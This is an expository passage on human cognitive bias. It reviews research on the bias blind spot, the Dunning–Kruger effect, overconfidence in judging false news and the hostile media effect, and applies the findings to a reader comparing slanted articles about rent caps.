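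Hearing the tapes made no difference to how much bias observers saw, even though only 3 of the 27 test-takers showed any sign on tape of suspecting that they might be biased. Most observers accepted the recordings as genuine, so they evidently thought that a person could be biased without having a biased thought. They were right, and the test-takers could have applied the same reasoning to themselves.

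People seem to define bias differently for themselves than for others. Pronin and Kugler asked students what it might mean to be biased at a roulette table after four reds in a row. The students chose between a thought (black must be due) and an action (placing an unusually large bet on black). When the question was about "you", 68% chose the thought, compared with 42% when it was about a woman called Linda.

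In their most direct test, Pronin and Kugler tried to weaken people's trust in introspection. Students read an article, supposedly from *Science*, called "Unaware of Our Unawareness". It described classic experiments on unconscious influences and explained why people miss these influences when they look inward. A control group read an unrelated scientific article. In what seemed to be a separate experiment, everyone then rated how prone they were to various biases compared with their classmates. The control group rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, as people usually do, while the students who had read about unconscious influences showed no such gap.

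This is the best evidence for the mechanism, because the gap closed when the experimenters changed what people believed about introspection. But students who have just read that people can't detect their own biases might also feel foolish claiming to be an exception. The result concerns only how students rated themselves. In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2006), Pronin leaves open whether such lessons lead people to correct their biases.

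### Knowing that the method is biased

In the studies so far, people had little reason to suspect their own judgments. *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies* (Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in which they did have a reason. Pacific Standard's *What, Me Biased?* describes two of the three experiments, one with 74 Princeton students and the other with 85 adults online. Participants rated the artistic merit of 80 paintings on a 9-point scale. Half of them pressed a button to see the artist's name before rating each painting, and the other half saw no names. The button showed a famous artist's name for half of the paintings and a name from a phone book for the rest.

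Participants who saw the names agreed that this way of judging was open to bias. They then rated the paintings with famous names higher, while participants who saw no names rated the two sets the same. Yet those who had seen the names considered their own ratings just as objective as the other group did. The researchers warned the online participants that famous names could push ratings up, and asked beforehand how biased they expected to be. After using the biased method, these participants were more convinced of their objectivity than before.

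In the remaining experiment, people who had just failed a test had to judge its quality, some by concentrating on its weaknesses. They too called this method biased but themselves relatively objective. They may have believed they had corrected for the bias, and some may have done so, but on average the ratings were still slanted.

Feeling objective may even make people more biased. *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* describes earlier research in which people prompted to think of themselves as objective were more likely to discriminate against women when hiring. The proposed reason is that people who feel objective trust whatever comes to mind, including stereotypes.

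### Naive realism and self-flattery

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross treat naive realism as a second source of the blind spot. Someone who thinks she sees the facts as they are expects other reasonable people to see them the same way. When they don't, she may first assume they lack information. If they have the same information and still disagree, she concludes that something is biasing their judgment.

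A third source is self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself. Bias reflects badly on a person, so people are reluctant to see it in themselves.

All three lead people to rate themselves as less biased than others, but they have different implications for who else should seem unbiased. The introspection illusion alone gives a person no reason to see strangers who agree with her as unbiased, because she cannot introspect for them, but naive realism does. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross report a survey, conducted after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which respondents chose among five positions on American policy towards Afghanistan. Half rated what had influenced their own view, and half rated what had influenced other people who held that view. The two groups gave similar ratings, with logic and knowledge rated as strong influences and wishful thinking as a weak one. Both groups saw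 more bias behind the positions they rejected, and the most behind the one they found least acceptable.

In another study, Stanford students read an anonymous student's opinions on ten issues. The more they disagreed with the other student, the less they thought good reasons outweighed biases in that student's views (a correlation of −0.47). This was mainly because they gave the student less credit for good reasons (−0.58), and they were only slightly more inclined to see bias (0.18).

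Ehrlinger and colleagues found that people show the same favouritism towards their own side when they have a stake in a dispute. Students imagined a university panel on either affirmative action or opening the varsity weight room to intramural athletes. They then marked on a 16-centimetre line whether a panel member's ethnicity or athletic status would help that person see the issue clearly (above zero) or hinder them (below zero).

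| Students judging | Panel member from their own group | Panel member from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| White students | 0.53 | −1.89 |
| Minority students | 2.86 | −2.40 |
| Varsity athletes | 2.41 | −4.22 |
| Intramural athletes | 0.90 | −2.14 |

Students in all four groups thought that a stake in the dispute distorted the other side's view more than their own side's. Ehrlinger and colleagues suggest that people assume others in the same position think as they do. Loyalty to one's group would produce the same results, so naive realism may not be the only cause.

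Some evidence also distinguishes self-flattery from the introspection illusion. The northeastern students presumably all wanted to look fair, yet those who could not use the purple paper as an excuse admitted to more bias. Self-flattery alone does not explain why an article on unconscious influences should close the gap. It still plays some part, since Cruz and Mata found that people admit more readily to desirable biases.

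*Developing the Bias Blind Spot* reports that children as young as 7 already think others are more likely than themselves to behave in a biased way. This finding is less useful for separating the causes, because at about that age children start to reflect on introspection and are also only beginning to understand that people can be biased at all.

### Kelly's alternative

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), argues that part of the asymmetry follows from having beliefs at all. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, while one that reads too high on some days and too low on others is unreliable.

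Suppose the rent reader and a friend each estimate how far rent caps reduced new building in ten cities, and his figure is about five percentage points higher than hers every time. If her figures are right, his are wrong in the same direction in all ten cities, which is a bias on Kelly's definition. So as long as she stands by her figures, she has to regard his as biased, even if she knows nothing about his motives, and he has to think the same of hers. If his figures had been higher in five cities and lower in five, she would only have to think he was mistaken.

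A person may notice that someone else's figures are too low, but she can't find the same fault in her own. If she came to think they were too low, she would raise them, and the new figures would then seem right to her. This is why Kelly holds, in his talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, that introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to tell whether we are biased. Even a person with no psychological quirks would face this problem. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross noticed it too, and admit that their claim is "dangerously close to being tautological", since people who knew that something was distorting a judgment would normally correct it.

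Kelly's argument explains why people see more bias in others the more they disagree with them, and why they excuse strangers who share their views. It also helps to explain why people admit to bias in general but not in the judgment they have just made. The rent reader can consistently believe that some of her opinions are biased, but she can't consistently believe a particular figure while thinking it is too low. Before rating the paintings, people could expect to be biased, but once they had given a painting a 7, they thought it deserved a 7.

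Other results don't follow from having beliefs, and the introspection illusion explains them better. In the blind spot surveys, nobody had disagreed with the participants. A student can keep all her opinions and still accept that she is as prone to bias as her classmates. The students with the purple paper opposed the admissions plan whether or not they had an excuse for their irritation, but the excuse changed how biased they felt. Reading about unconscious influences closed the gap without giving students any reason to change their opinions on other subjects.

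Kelly's argument also doesn't settle whether the rent reader should keep her figures. She has to regard her friend as biased only if she keeps them, and ten disagreements in the same direction might be a good reason to reconsider them.

### Why a congenial sentence feels like information

The tenants' article calls recent rent rises "extortionate". The reader already agrees, so she takes the word as a description of the rents and doesn't notice that it is meant to influence her. If she asks herself whether it swayed her, she finds an opinion she already held and some true facts about a family who had to move. She doesn't feel influenced because the article supports what she already believed. Looking inward also can't show her that the article left out the drop in new construction.

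The phrase "rent seizure" in the landlords' article contradicts her view and annoys her. The northeastern students took their annoyance as a sign that they might be biased, unless they could blame the paper for it. She can blame the writer, who did use a loaded phrase, so she treats her annoyance as evidence against the article and sees no reason to suspect herself of bias.

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross make a similar point about persuasion. When people find a message convincing, they feel that they have responded to it appropriately, not that they have given in to influence. Pronin and her colleagues cite studies in which people considered themselves less susceptible than others to messages they disapproved of, such as sexist portrayals, but not to advertisements for organ donation. People also didn't consider themselves less susceptible to emotional appeals, perhaps because they can feel those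 working. So the rent reader might admit that the story of the family moved her but deny that the wording did.

Applying these findings to reading is partly an inference, since none of these experiments asked people to find the slant in articles for and against their own side. The closest is the study of ballot measures, in which a party's name on a measure changed how people voted, and voters who had not consciously thought about their party were less likely to say it had influenced them.

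## How self-rated skill at spotting false news compares with measured skill

The blind spot questionnaires compare one opinion with another, so they can't show who is mistaken. Research on false news can, because fact-checkers have already determined which headlines are false. Researchers can show people a mix of true and false headlines, score their answers, and compare the scores with people's ratings of their own ability.

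Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021), in *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, compared self-rated with measured skill among 8,285 Americans in two YouGov surveys, conducted during and after the 2018 midterm elections. Respondents rated the accuracy of 12 headlines, formatted as they would appear on Facebook, from 1 to 4. Eight came from mainstream outlets and four were from stories that fact-checkers had found false, and half of each kind favored Democrats and half Republicans. Each respondent's score was their average rating for the mainstream headlines minus their average for the false ones. In the first survey these averages were 2.68 and 1.90, for an average score of 0.78. Someone who believes every headline scores 0, as does someone who doubts every headline, so the score measures discernment and mostly leaves out the response threshold.

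Respondents then rated themselves from 1 (worse than 99% of Americans) to 100 (better than 99%), once on their general ability to recognise made-up news and once on how they had just done. Lyons and colleagues averaged the two ratings. On average, respondents put themselves at the 69th percentile, and about 90% put themselves above the middle. Seventy-three percent ranked themselves higher than their scores warranted. The average respondent overplaced themselves by 22 percentile points, and about a fifth did so by 50 points or more. YouGov picked the respondents to resemble the US population, so their high self-ratings can't be explained in the same way as those of the Stanford students in the first blind spot survey, who might really have been less biased than the average American.

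### How weak the link is

The 2021 paper reports correlations between rated and actual skill of 0.08 in one survey and 0.10 in the other. Dobbs and colleagues cite these figures as a sign of unusually poor self-knowledge, but the figures probably understate the link. In *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2025) reanalyzed the 2018 data and report 0.08 and 0.10 as the correlations for false headlines alone, and 0.22 and 0.24 for the score that counts both true and false headlines.

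The first paper's other figures support the higher pair. In the first survey, self-ratings had a standard deviation of 18.6 and the gaps between self-rating and actual rank had one of 30.8. Percentile ranks always have a standard deviation of about 28.9. Those three numbers fix the correlation, r:

30.8² = 18.6² + 28.9² − 2 × r × 18.6 × 28.9

Self-rated and measured skill at spotting false news are weakly correlated, with an r of about 0.22. Someone who rated herself at the 88th percentile, one standard deviation above the average self-rating, would typically have ranked around the 54th, while someone who rated herself at the 51st would typically have ranked around the 41st. A 37-point difference in self-rating therefore corresponds to a difference of about 13 points in measured rank. Dobbs and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.30 as roughly typical for people's knowledge of their own abilities,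 so people seem to judge their skill with news only a little worse than their other skills.

### Are the worst performers the most deluded?

In the 2018 surveys, the quarter of respondents with the lowest scores rated themselves on average at the 63rd or 64th percentile, and the top quarter rated themselves at the 74th. The people who do worst overrate themselves most, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who described it in 1999, argued that people who lack the knowledge to do a task well also lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. For example, judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical sentence. In popular retellings, this has become the claim that unintelligent people can't recognize their own lack of intelligence.

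But suppose that nobody had any insight and everybody simply answered 69. The true ranks of the bottom quarter centre on about the 13th percentile, so those people would overplace themselves by 56 points. The second quarter would overplace themselves by about 31 points and the third by about 6, while the top quarter, centred on about the 88th percentile, would underplace themselves by 19. The bottom quarter would look the most deluded, although they had given the same answer as everyone else. A raised average and a weak correlation are enough to draw the famous graph:

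| | Bottom quarter (true rank about 13) | Top quarter (true rank about 88) |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone answers 69 | 69, too high by 56 | 69, too low by 19 |
| If the correlation is 0.22 | 64, too high by 51 | 75, too low by 13 |
| Lyons and colleagues, first survey | 63, too high by 50 | 74, too low by 14 |

Respondents' self-ratings were closer to their measured skill than they would have been if respondents had no insight into their own ability, but only by about 5 or 6 points in each group.

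Luck exaggerates the pattern further. With only 12 headlines, a reader of average skill can land in the bottom quarter by happening to misjudge two or three, and her sensible self-rating then counts as overplacement. On another set of headlines, she would score nearer the middle. This is regression to the mean, and it arises whenever researchers use the same score to sort people into groups and to measure the error in their self-ratings.

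The statistical argument goes back at least to Krueger and Mueller (2002), who attributed the pattern to regression to the mean combined with people's habit of rating themselves above average. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add the limits of the scale as a cause. They had 665 students in Moscow predict their exam grades out of 100, with a bonus point for coming within three points. A student who usually gets 95 has little room to guess too high and plenty to guess too low, and the reverse is true of a weak student. A model with only random error and those limits reproduced the curve almost exactly. But Magnus and Peresetsky subtracted each year's average error before fitting the model, so the model can't explain why Americans, on average, place themselves at the 69th percentile.

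McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested this more directly by measuring insight separately. They gave 151 students and graduates one set of visual puzzles to establish their skill and a second set to compare with their self-estimates, which removes most of the regression problem. The pattern still appeared, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and overplacement. But participants also rated their confidence after each puzzle in the second set, and these ratings don't fit the double burden. Weak performers were less confident than strong ones and used the information they had just as well. In the statistical model, differences in performance produced the pattern, while differences in insight slightly reduced it.

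In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) answers a critical magazine feature by McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*. He cites a study that sorted economics students by their earlier grades and still found the Dunning-Kruger pattern in their exam predictions, though it was somewhat weaker. In another study, with over 3,500 people in each of two experiments, the model that best fitted the self-ratings was one in which poor performers were worse at judging their own answers. McIntosh and Della Sala point out in their reply, *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2022), that this assumption improved the fit only slightly, and only at the extremes of ability.

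Dunning also describes 95 medical students who took a test of resuscitation skills. Thirty-six failed, and only three of them realised it before they saw a video of themselves. This doesn't prove that the students who failed had less insight, even though arguments about percentiles don't seem to apply here. If all 95 had assumed that they passed, the 36 would have been wrong and the other 59 right. Dunning's example about compound interest is better. Some people believe that savings grow in a straight line, so they are sure that £100 at 5% becomes £200 after 20 years, when the answer is £265. People with no theory of how savings grow know that they are guessing. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that cases like this exist. A reader who believed that sober wording is a sign of a true story could be confidently wrong about news in the same way.

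In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski reported evidence against the effect, finding that people at every level of intelligence misjudged their own about equally. According to *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023), this result probably came from how they recoded the self-ratings.

Both sides agree that the pattern exists, and Dunning is right that the errors are real whatever causes them. A person in the bottom quarter who believes she is at the 63rd percentile is wrong by 50 points, even if she only gave the usual answer. But if the critics are right about the cause, good performers have little reason to feel vindicated, because they gave nearly the same answer and it happened to be closer to their true rank.

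### Whether overrating oneself does harm

Some of the 2018 respondents had agreed to share their web browsing data. After the surveys, 6–7% of them visited at least one of 673 sites that researchers had identified as producers of false news. Respondents near the top for overplacement were about 6 percentage points more likely to visit one than respondents near the bottom. Overplacement had no clear link with visits to mainstream news sites, so overconfident respondents were not simply reading more news. The link with false news sites was clear in the first survey but not in the second, which had browsing data for only 767 people.

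Overplacement is a person's self-rating minus their actual rank, so poor skill raises it even when the self-rating is ordinary. Some studies find that people who can't tell false news from true are the most likely to share it, which McIntosh and Della Sala compare to showing that slow runners tend to lose races. Lyons and colleagues had recognised this problem and also analysed self-rating and skill separately. In that analysis, skill predicted visits to false news sites. Self-rating had a coefficient of about the same size, but it was too uncertain to rule out chance. Lyons and colleagues add that two survey questions measure self-rating less precisely than 12 headlines measure skill, so self-rating may matter more than it appears to.

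The results on sharing are clearer. Among people of equal skill, those who rated themselves higher were more willing to like or share false stories. But their preference for true stories over false ones was no weaker, which suggests that people who think well of their judgment share more stories of both kinds.

In the 2025 study, Lyons and colleagues repeated the exercise with health news. They asked 593 Americans to judge 18 headlines about cancer, 12 accurate and 6 inaccurate, and then to estimate their rank among Americans, as in 2018, and how many headlines they had judged correctly. On average, participants placed themselves at the 62nd percentile and overestimated their rank by 10 points, less than half the 2018 figure. Another 130 people, over a fifth of the group, answered "don't know".

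People were much better at guessing how many answers they got right than at ranking themselves against others. The median respondent guessed one too few, and 60% came within three of their actual score. Respondents barely overestimated their scores overall but still overrated their rank, as Moore and Healy would expect on an easy task. The score is only a rough measure of discernment, because a person who called every headline accurate would have scored 12.

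The bottom quarter again stood out, rating themselves at the 60th percentile. Lyons and colleagues describe them as especially overconfident compared with the bottom quarter in 2018, since they overestimated their rank by an average of 47 points, against 35 in the earlier study. But the averages in the 2018 paper give a gap of 50 points (63 minus 13), so the 35 probably comes from a different way of forming the groups. By simple subtraction, the least skilled overestimated themselves about equally in both studies.

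Lyons and colleagues also had about four weeks of respondents' browsing records and their answers on what causes cancer. People who overrated their skill relative to others were more likely to visit unreliable health sites and to hold false beliefs about the causes of cancer. When the researchers separated self-rating from actual skill, actual skill accounted for both links. Respondents who ranked ten points higher in actual skill were about 3 percentage points less likely to visit an unreliable site, whereas self-rating had no reliable link with visits or beliefs. Lyons and colleagues conclude that overconfidence about health news is probably a symptom of poor skill and does little harm by itself. Neither study can establish causes, because neither experimentally varied people's overconfidence.

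### How good people are at the task itself

A person can misjudge how her skill compares with other people's and still be right that she can usually tell true news from false. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated real news items, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false. People rated the true items as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference, and the true items had the higher average rating in every country. Among the 42,074 participants whose individual answers were available, about 80% rated true news as more accurate than false news overall.

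Participants also leaned towards doubt. They judged false items more accurately than true ones, by 0.32 standard deviations, though this lean depended on whether the news suited their politics. As with Reader B, part of what feels like skill at spotting false news may be a readiness to call things false.

The choice of headlines may affect measured skill more than anything the participants did. Most researchers took their false items from fact-checking sites. In three papers, with 10,170 Americans in all, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and had participants and fact-checkers rate them soon afterwards. These participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and they leaned towards believing what they read. Everyday news is probably more like these fresh headlines than like a set of famous falsehoods. Study participants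 may also be more careful than everyday readers because they are asked whether each item is accurate.

### Confidence in one headline at a time

Researchers can also ask people how sure they are of each answer as they give it, rather than asking them to rate themselves afterward. Dobbs and colleagues had 500 American partisans judge whether each of 140 headlines was true or false and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers then measured how well the confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, expressed as the d′ (the measure of discernment) that a person with perfect self-knowledge would need to produce the same ratings. Dividing this by the person's real d′ gives their metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answers, and 0 means that it is useless as a guide. The average was 0.86.

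Dobbs and colleagues found no differences in insight between the accuracy quarters when they sorted people by the even-numbered headlines and measured insight on the odd-numbered ones, or the other way round. When they used the same headlines for both, the least accurate quarter seemed to have the most insight, the reverse of the Dunning–Kruger effect. This was probably because a person who gets a low d′ by bad luck lands in the bottom quarter, and dividing by that low d′ inflates her insight ratio.

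Democrats were more accurate than Republicans, but the two groups had about the same metacognitive efficiency. On a smaller set of 64 headlines balanced between the parties, Republicans came out slightly ahead. *The political (a)symmetry of metacognitive insight into detecting misinformation* (Geers, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite, according to PsyPost's *Conservatives exhibit greater metacognitive inefficiency study finds*. Because the studies disagree on the direction of the difference, there is little reason to think that supporters of one party know their limits better.

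*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a Covid-19 quiz in which 2,043 hospital visitors rated both their overall knowledge and their certainty about each answer. The bottom quarter got about 35% of the answers right and the top quarter about 55%, yet people at every level rated their knowledge at close to 7 out of 10. The least knowledgeable were considerably less certain of their individual answers than the most knowledgeable. They evidently sensed that they were guessing, but their overall ratings didn't reflect this. In their own survey of 537 British adults, McIntosh and colleagues also found that people who knew less were less confident in their answers.

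Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, measured both people's general confidence and their confidence in specific judgments about news. To measure general confidence, they showed 503 Americans six very blurry pictures, had them choose between two descriptions of each, and asked how many they thought they had got right. The pictures were so hard that these estimates were unrelated to people's actual scores (a correlation of −0.02), so a high estimate reflects a confident temperament. Participants then judged 10 true and 10 false headlines and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7.

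When participants were surer of a particular judgment, they were better at telling true headlines from false ones, mostly because they were more likely to call true headlines true. Participants with more general confidence, who thought they had done well on the blurry pictures, were worse at telling the headlines apart. When Banerjee and colleagues used the two self-ranking questions from the 2018 surveys instead, the result was in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance. In a second sample of 498 people, confidence in single judgments again tracked accuracy, but general confidence showed no clear relation to it. General confidence therefore seems to be a useless or mildly misleading guide to skill with news.

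Confidence in a single judgment can also be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, people judging headlines chosen to be ambiguous were about as accurate when they were confident as when they were unsure. Headlines that were vague or tended to divide opinion made confident mistakes more likely.

### Which self-assessment deserves trust

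Reader A sorted 28 of the 40 rent sentences correctly. If she made perfect use of her information when rating her confidence in each answer, then under the standard signal detection model she would get about 16 right among the 20 sentences she felt surest of and about 12 among the other 20. She could therefore use her confidence ratings to decide which sentences to check.

Feeling sure is a better sign of being right in a more skilled reader. With the average d′ of 1.82 in the study by Dobbs and colleagues, she would get about 19 right among her surest 20 and 14 among the rest. When Reader A feels sure, she is right about as often as the better reader is overall. In their puzzle study, McIntosh and colleagues also found that weak performers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, because they had less information to go on. A person can use her confidence to rank her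 own answers and still not know how accurate she is overall.

A reader without test results would do better to ignore her impression of how she ranks against other people. In the first 2018 survey, the typical error in respondents' estimates of their own percentile (the root mean square, which weights large errors heavily) works out at about 38 points. It would have been about 29 if everyone had answered 50.

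Asking "how sure am I about this claim, and why?" is therefore better than relying on "I'm good at spotting this sort of thing". But the evidence for this comes from headlines that fact-checkers could rule true or false, while the slant in the rent articles lies in wording and omission, which no fact-checker has scored. If the reader feels sure that the tenants' article is fair, her position is closer to that of people judging ambiguous headlines, whose confidence was little guide to their accuracy.

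## Whether readers see slant in texts they agree with

The rent reader may be seeing more slant in the landlords' article than it contains, missing slant in the tenants' article, or both. Psychologists have studied exaggerated complaints of slant since the 1980s, mostly with news reports that neutral viewers find balanced. They have studied missed slant much less, because they first have to establish where a text is slanted.

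### Why both sides find the same news hostile

In September 1982, Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, soon after Israeli troops had moved into that part of the city. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre. The students rated the programmes from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in favour of Israel), with 5 as fair. The average rating was 2.9 among the 68 pro-Israeli students, 6.7 among the 27 pro-Arab students and 3.8 among the 49 neutral students. Each side thought the same broadcasts favoured the other, which researchers now call the hostile media effect.

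Vallone and colleagues describe two ways in which this could happen. If one side thinks the truth is black and the other thinks it is white, both will complain about a grey report, even though they agree that it is grey. The two sides may also disagree about what the report contains. The study found evidence of both. Pro-Arab students thought 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. When the researchers statistically controlled for these impressions, the two groups still disagreed about whether the programmes were fair.

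Vallone and colleagues argue that the effect comes from the same source as myside bias, even though myside bias should lead people to find support for their own side. They reason that someone who has long accepted evidence for her side and picked apart evidence against it will believe that nearly all the good evidence supports her side, so an even mixture will seem skewed to her. On both sides, students who rated their own knowledge of the conflict higher saw more hostility towards their side (correlations of 0.31 and 0.41).

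The ratings of 2.9 and 6.7 can't both be right, but the study doesn't show who was wrong, because Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of fairness. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every measure, but the neutral students who knew most about the conflict fell about midway between the two sides.

The effect also doesn't always appear. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 voters, and 66% said the media had been fair. Among those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed supporters of both candidates newspaper and magazine articles and found no general tendency to see them as biased against their own side. Few of these participants still had strong feelings about the campaign.

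Krismer's master's thesis, *The Hostile Media Effect* (2020), pooled 46 results from 23 studies in which opposing partisans judged the same material. The two sides' ratings differed by 0.67 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.42 to 0.93. If the ratings follow bell curves, about three-quarters of one side's partisans rate a text as kinder to their opponents than the average opponent does. Krismer criticises the methods of an earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim (2011), but the two estimates are close. Hansen and Kim pooled 34 studies and found a correlation of 0.296, which converts to a difference of about 0.62 standard deviations.

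Some of the hostility may come from hasty overall impressions. Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, had 102 people judge an objective newspaper article. They saw less bias when they judged specific parts with the text in front of them than when they judged the whole article from memory. Those who judged the whole first then saw more bias in the individual parts. The rent reader may likewise see less bias in the landlords' article if she rereads it sentence by sentence before judging it.

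### Judging whole articles that really are slanted

A reader who sees too much bias in balanced news could still notice all the slant in articles she agrees with. Studies with openly slanted texts come closer to testing whether readers do. Krismer describes a "relative" hostile media effect, in which both sides agree on which way a text leans, but the side it favours sees less slant than the other side does.

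In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022) gave 985 Americans one of four articles about abortion or gun laws. The researchers chose strongly slanted articles from Breitbart, HuffPost and the Washington Post and removed the names of the sources. Readers rated an article as less biased when it matched their politics. They saw more bias overall when a warning before the article told them to "Read consciously" and not to be fooled, or when slanted phrases were highlighted and briefly explained. Neither method closed the gap in ratings between articles readers agreed with and articles they opposed. A label giving the source's place on the political spectrum had no reliable effect on perceived bias, and readers' attitudes to the topics did not change. In another experiment, *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news*, labels also made no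 difference to how biased the articles seemed overall.

Spinde and colleagues calculate an article's bias score by averaging readers' ratings of how fair, partial, acceptable, trustworthy and persuasive it is. A person who agrees with an article will find it more persuasive and acceptable, even if she has noticed every loaded word in it. So the gap may partly reflect agreement rather than missed slant. To separate the two, a researcher has to ask readers to point to the slant.

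### Marking the slanted words

Hinterreiter and five co-authors did this with 214 Americans in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026). They took 15 statements of 40 to 70 words from news articles by left, centre and right outlets, nine about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and six about abortion. Three researchers experienced in such work then marked the slanted words. In one statement, all three marked "Team Blue made a risky bet", and two also marked "curdling" in a phrase about the economy.

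Participants first learned what slanted language is. They then read the nine Twitter statements, either with one of six visual aids or with none, and rated how biased each one was. Finally, they read the abortion statements without any aid and clicked on the words they thought were slanted. This step tested whether they could apply what they had learned from the aid to a new topic.

Hinterreiter scored the clicks in two ways. One was d′, the measure of discernment. The other was F1, which combines recall (the share of the experts' slanted words that a reader marked) with precision (the share of the reader's marks that the experts had also made):

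F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On average, readers marked about a third of the slanted words (recall 0.32), and about three-quarters of the words they marked were on the experts' list (precision 0.76). Their average F1 was 0.474. Their average d′ was 1.08, close to the 1.05 of the invented Reader A, who flagged slanted sentences much more freely.

| Aid during the first phase | What it showed | F1 | d′ |
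|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | the slanted words, shaded grey | 0.510 | 1.276 |
| Gauge | share of slanted words, labelled low, medium or high | 0.526 | 1.203 |
| Trust score | up to six shields | 0.488 | 1.168 |
| Emotionality | shares of positive, negative and neutral feeling | 0.474 | 1.077 |
| Political scale | the outlet's place from left to right | 0.446 | 1.001 |
| Bar | share of slanted words, without labels | 0.430 | 0.941 |
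| None | | 0.427 | 0.957 |

Only the highlights clearly improved discernment, raising d′ by 0.25 (margin of error 0.05 to 0.46) after allowing for differences between the groups. Recall rose from 0.25 without an aid to 0.37 with highlights, and precision from 0.77 to 0.82. The gauge raised F1 about as much as the highlights did but had no reliable effect on d′. It may mainly have changed people's response threshold by teaching them how many words to mark, whereas the highlighted examples seem to have taught them something about which words to mark. The study was slightly too small to rule out modest effects of the other aids.

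Hinterreiter concludes that agreement between the reader and the statement was the strongest predictor of poorer detection, and that no aid overrode it. The regression results support a weaker version of this. The model first estimates how agreement affects moderates, and then how much that effect differs for liberals and for conservatives. Agreement went with better detection among moderates. Adding the figures together gives the difference between congenial and other statements for each group:

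| Change in score | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Moderates, congenial statements | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| Liberals, congenial statements | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Conservatives, congenial statements | +0.03 | −0.10 |
| Everyone, highlights instead of no aid | +0.06 | +0.25 |

Partisans on both sides were a little worse at telling slanted from fair words in statements that suited them, and the loss in d′ was less than half the gain from highlights. The large coefficients in the paper compare partisans with moderates, so they don't show whether partisans did reliably worse on those statements than on others. Hinterreiter gives no margins of error for the sums in the table.

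The small number of statements is another reason for caution. If the six abortion statements were evenly divided three ways, only two were liberal. If the slanted words in those two happened to be hard for anyone to spot, liberals would seem to do worse on congenial statements and conservatives better, as they do in the F1 scores. The d′ scores fit this explanation less well, since both groups did slightly worse on congenial statements. The sample also leaned liberal, and Hinterreiter draws no firm conclusions about conservatives.

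After each statement, participants rated how far they agreed that it was biased, on a six-step scale. Liberals rated congenial statements about 0.3 steps more biased than other statements, even though they were worse at marking the slanted words in them. Hinterreiter suggests that liberals sensed the slant but could not locate it, because their own side's phrases seemed natural to them. Some may also have wanted to seem fair by criticising their own side. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037), and it conflicts with the much larger study by Spinde and colleagues, in which readers saw less bias in congenial articles.

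Liberals responded to slant in statements they agreed with. They rated their trust in lightly slanted liberal statements at 5.04 out of 7, and in heavily slanted ones at 4.12. So partisans can lose some trust in a text from their own side when its wording is extreme.

Readers may notice loaded language mostly when it is emotional. Ratings of how emotional and how biased a statement was correlated at 0.71. A calm text that favours one side could therefore pass as fair. Hinterreiter tested only wording, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would notice what the tenants' article leaves out.

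### Whether people accept congenial headlines too easily

Studies of true and false headlines have far more participants. They test belief in claims rather than the ability to notice slant, but they show how agreement affects judgment when there is a right answer.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, analysed 256,337 judgments by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments. People were more likely to call a headline true if it suited their party, whether or not it was true. They were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones whether the headlines suited their party or the other one. In the statistical model, agreement shifted the threshold for calling a headline true by 0.29 (interval 0.22 to 0.37). Its effect on the ability to tell true from false was 0.1, with an interval that included zero. Democrats and Republicans did not clearly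 differ in this.

A shift in threshold can leave the total number of errors unchanged. Suppose a reader has a d′ of 1.19, the average that Sultan and colleagues found, and lowers her threshold by 0.3 standard deviations for congenial headlines while raising it by the same amount for opposing ones. She would behave as follows:

| | True headlines she believes | False headlines she believes | Right answers overall |
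|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 81% | 38% | 72% |
| Opposing | 62% | 19% | 72% |

A reader might be equally accurate on headlines from both political sides, yet believe twice as many false ones from her own side and wrongly reject more true ones from the other. She might also reject 81% of the other side's false headlines, and if she looks back only at her successes with that side's headlines, those rejections are what she will remember.

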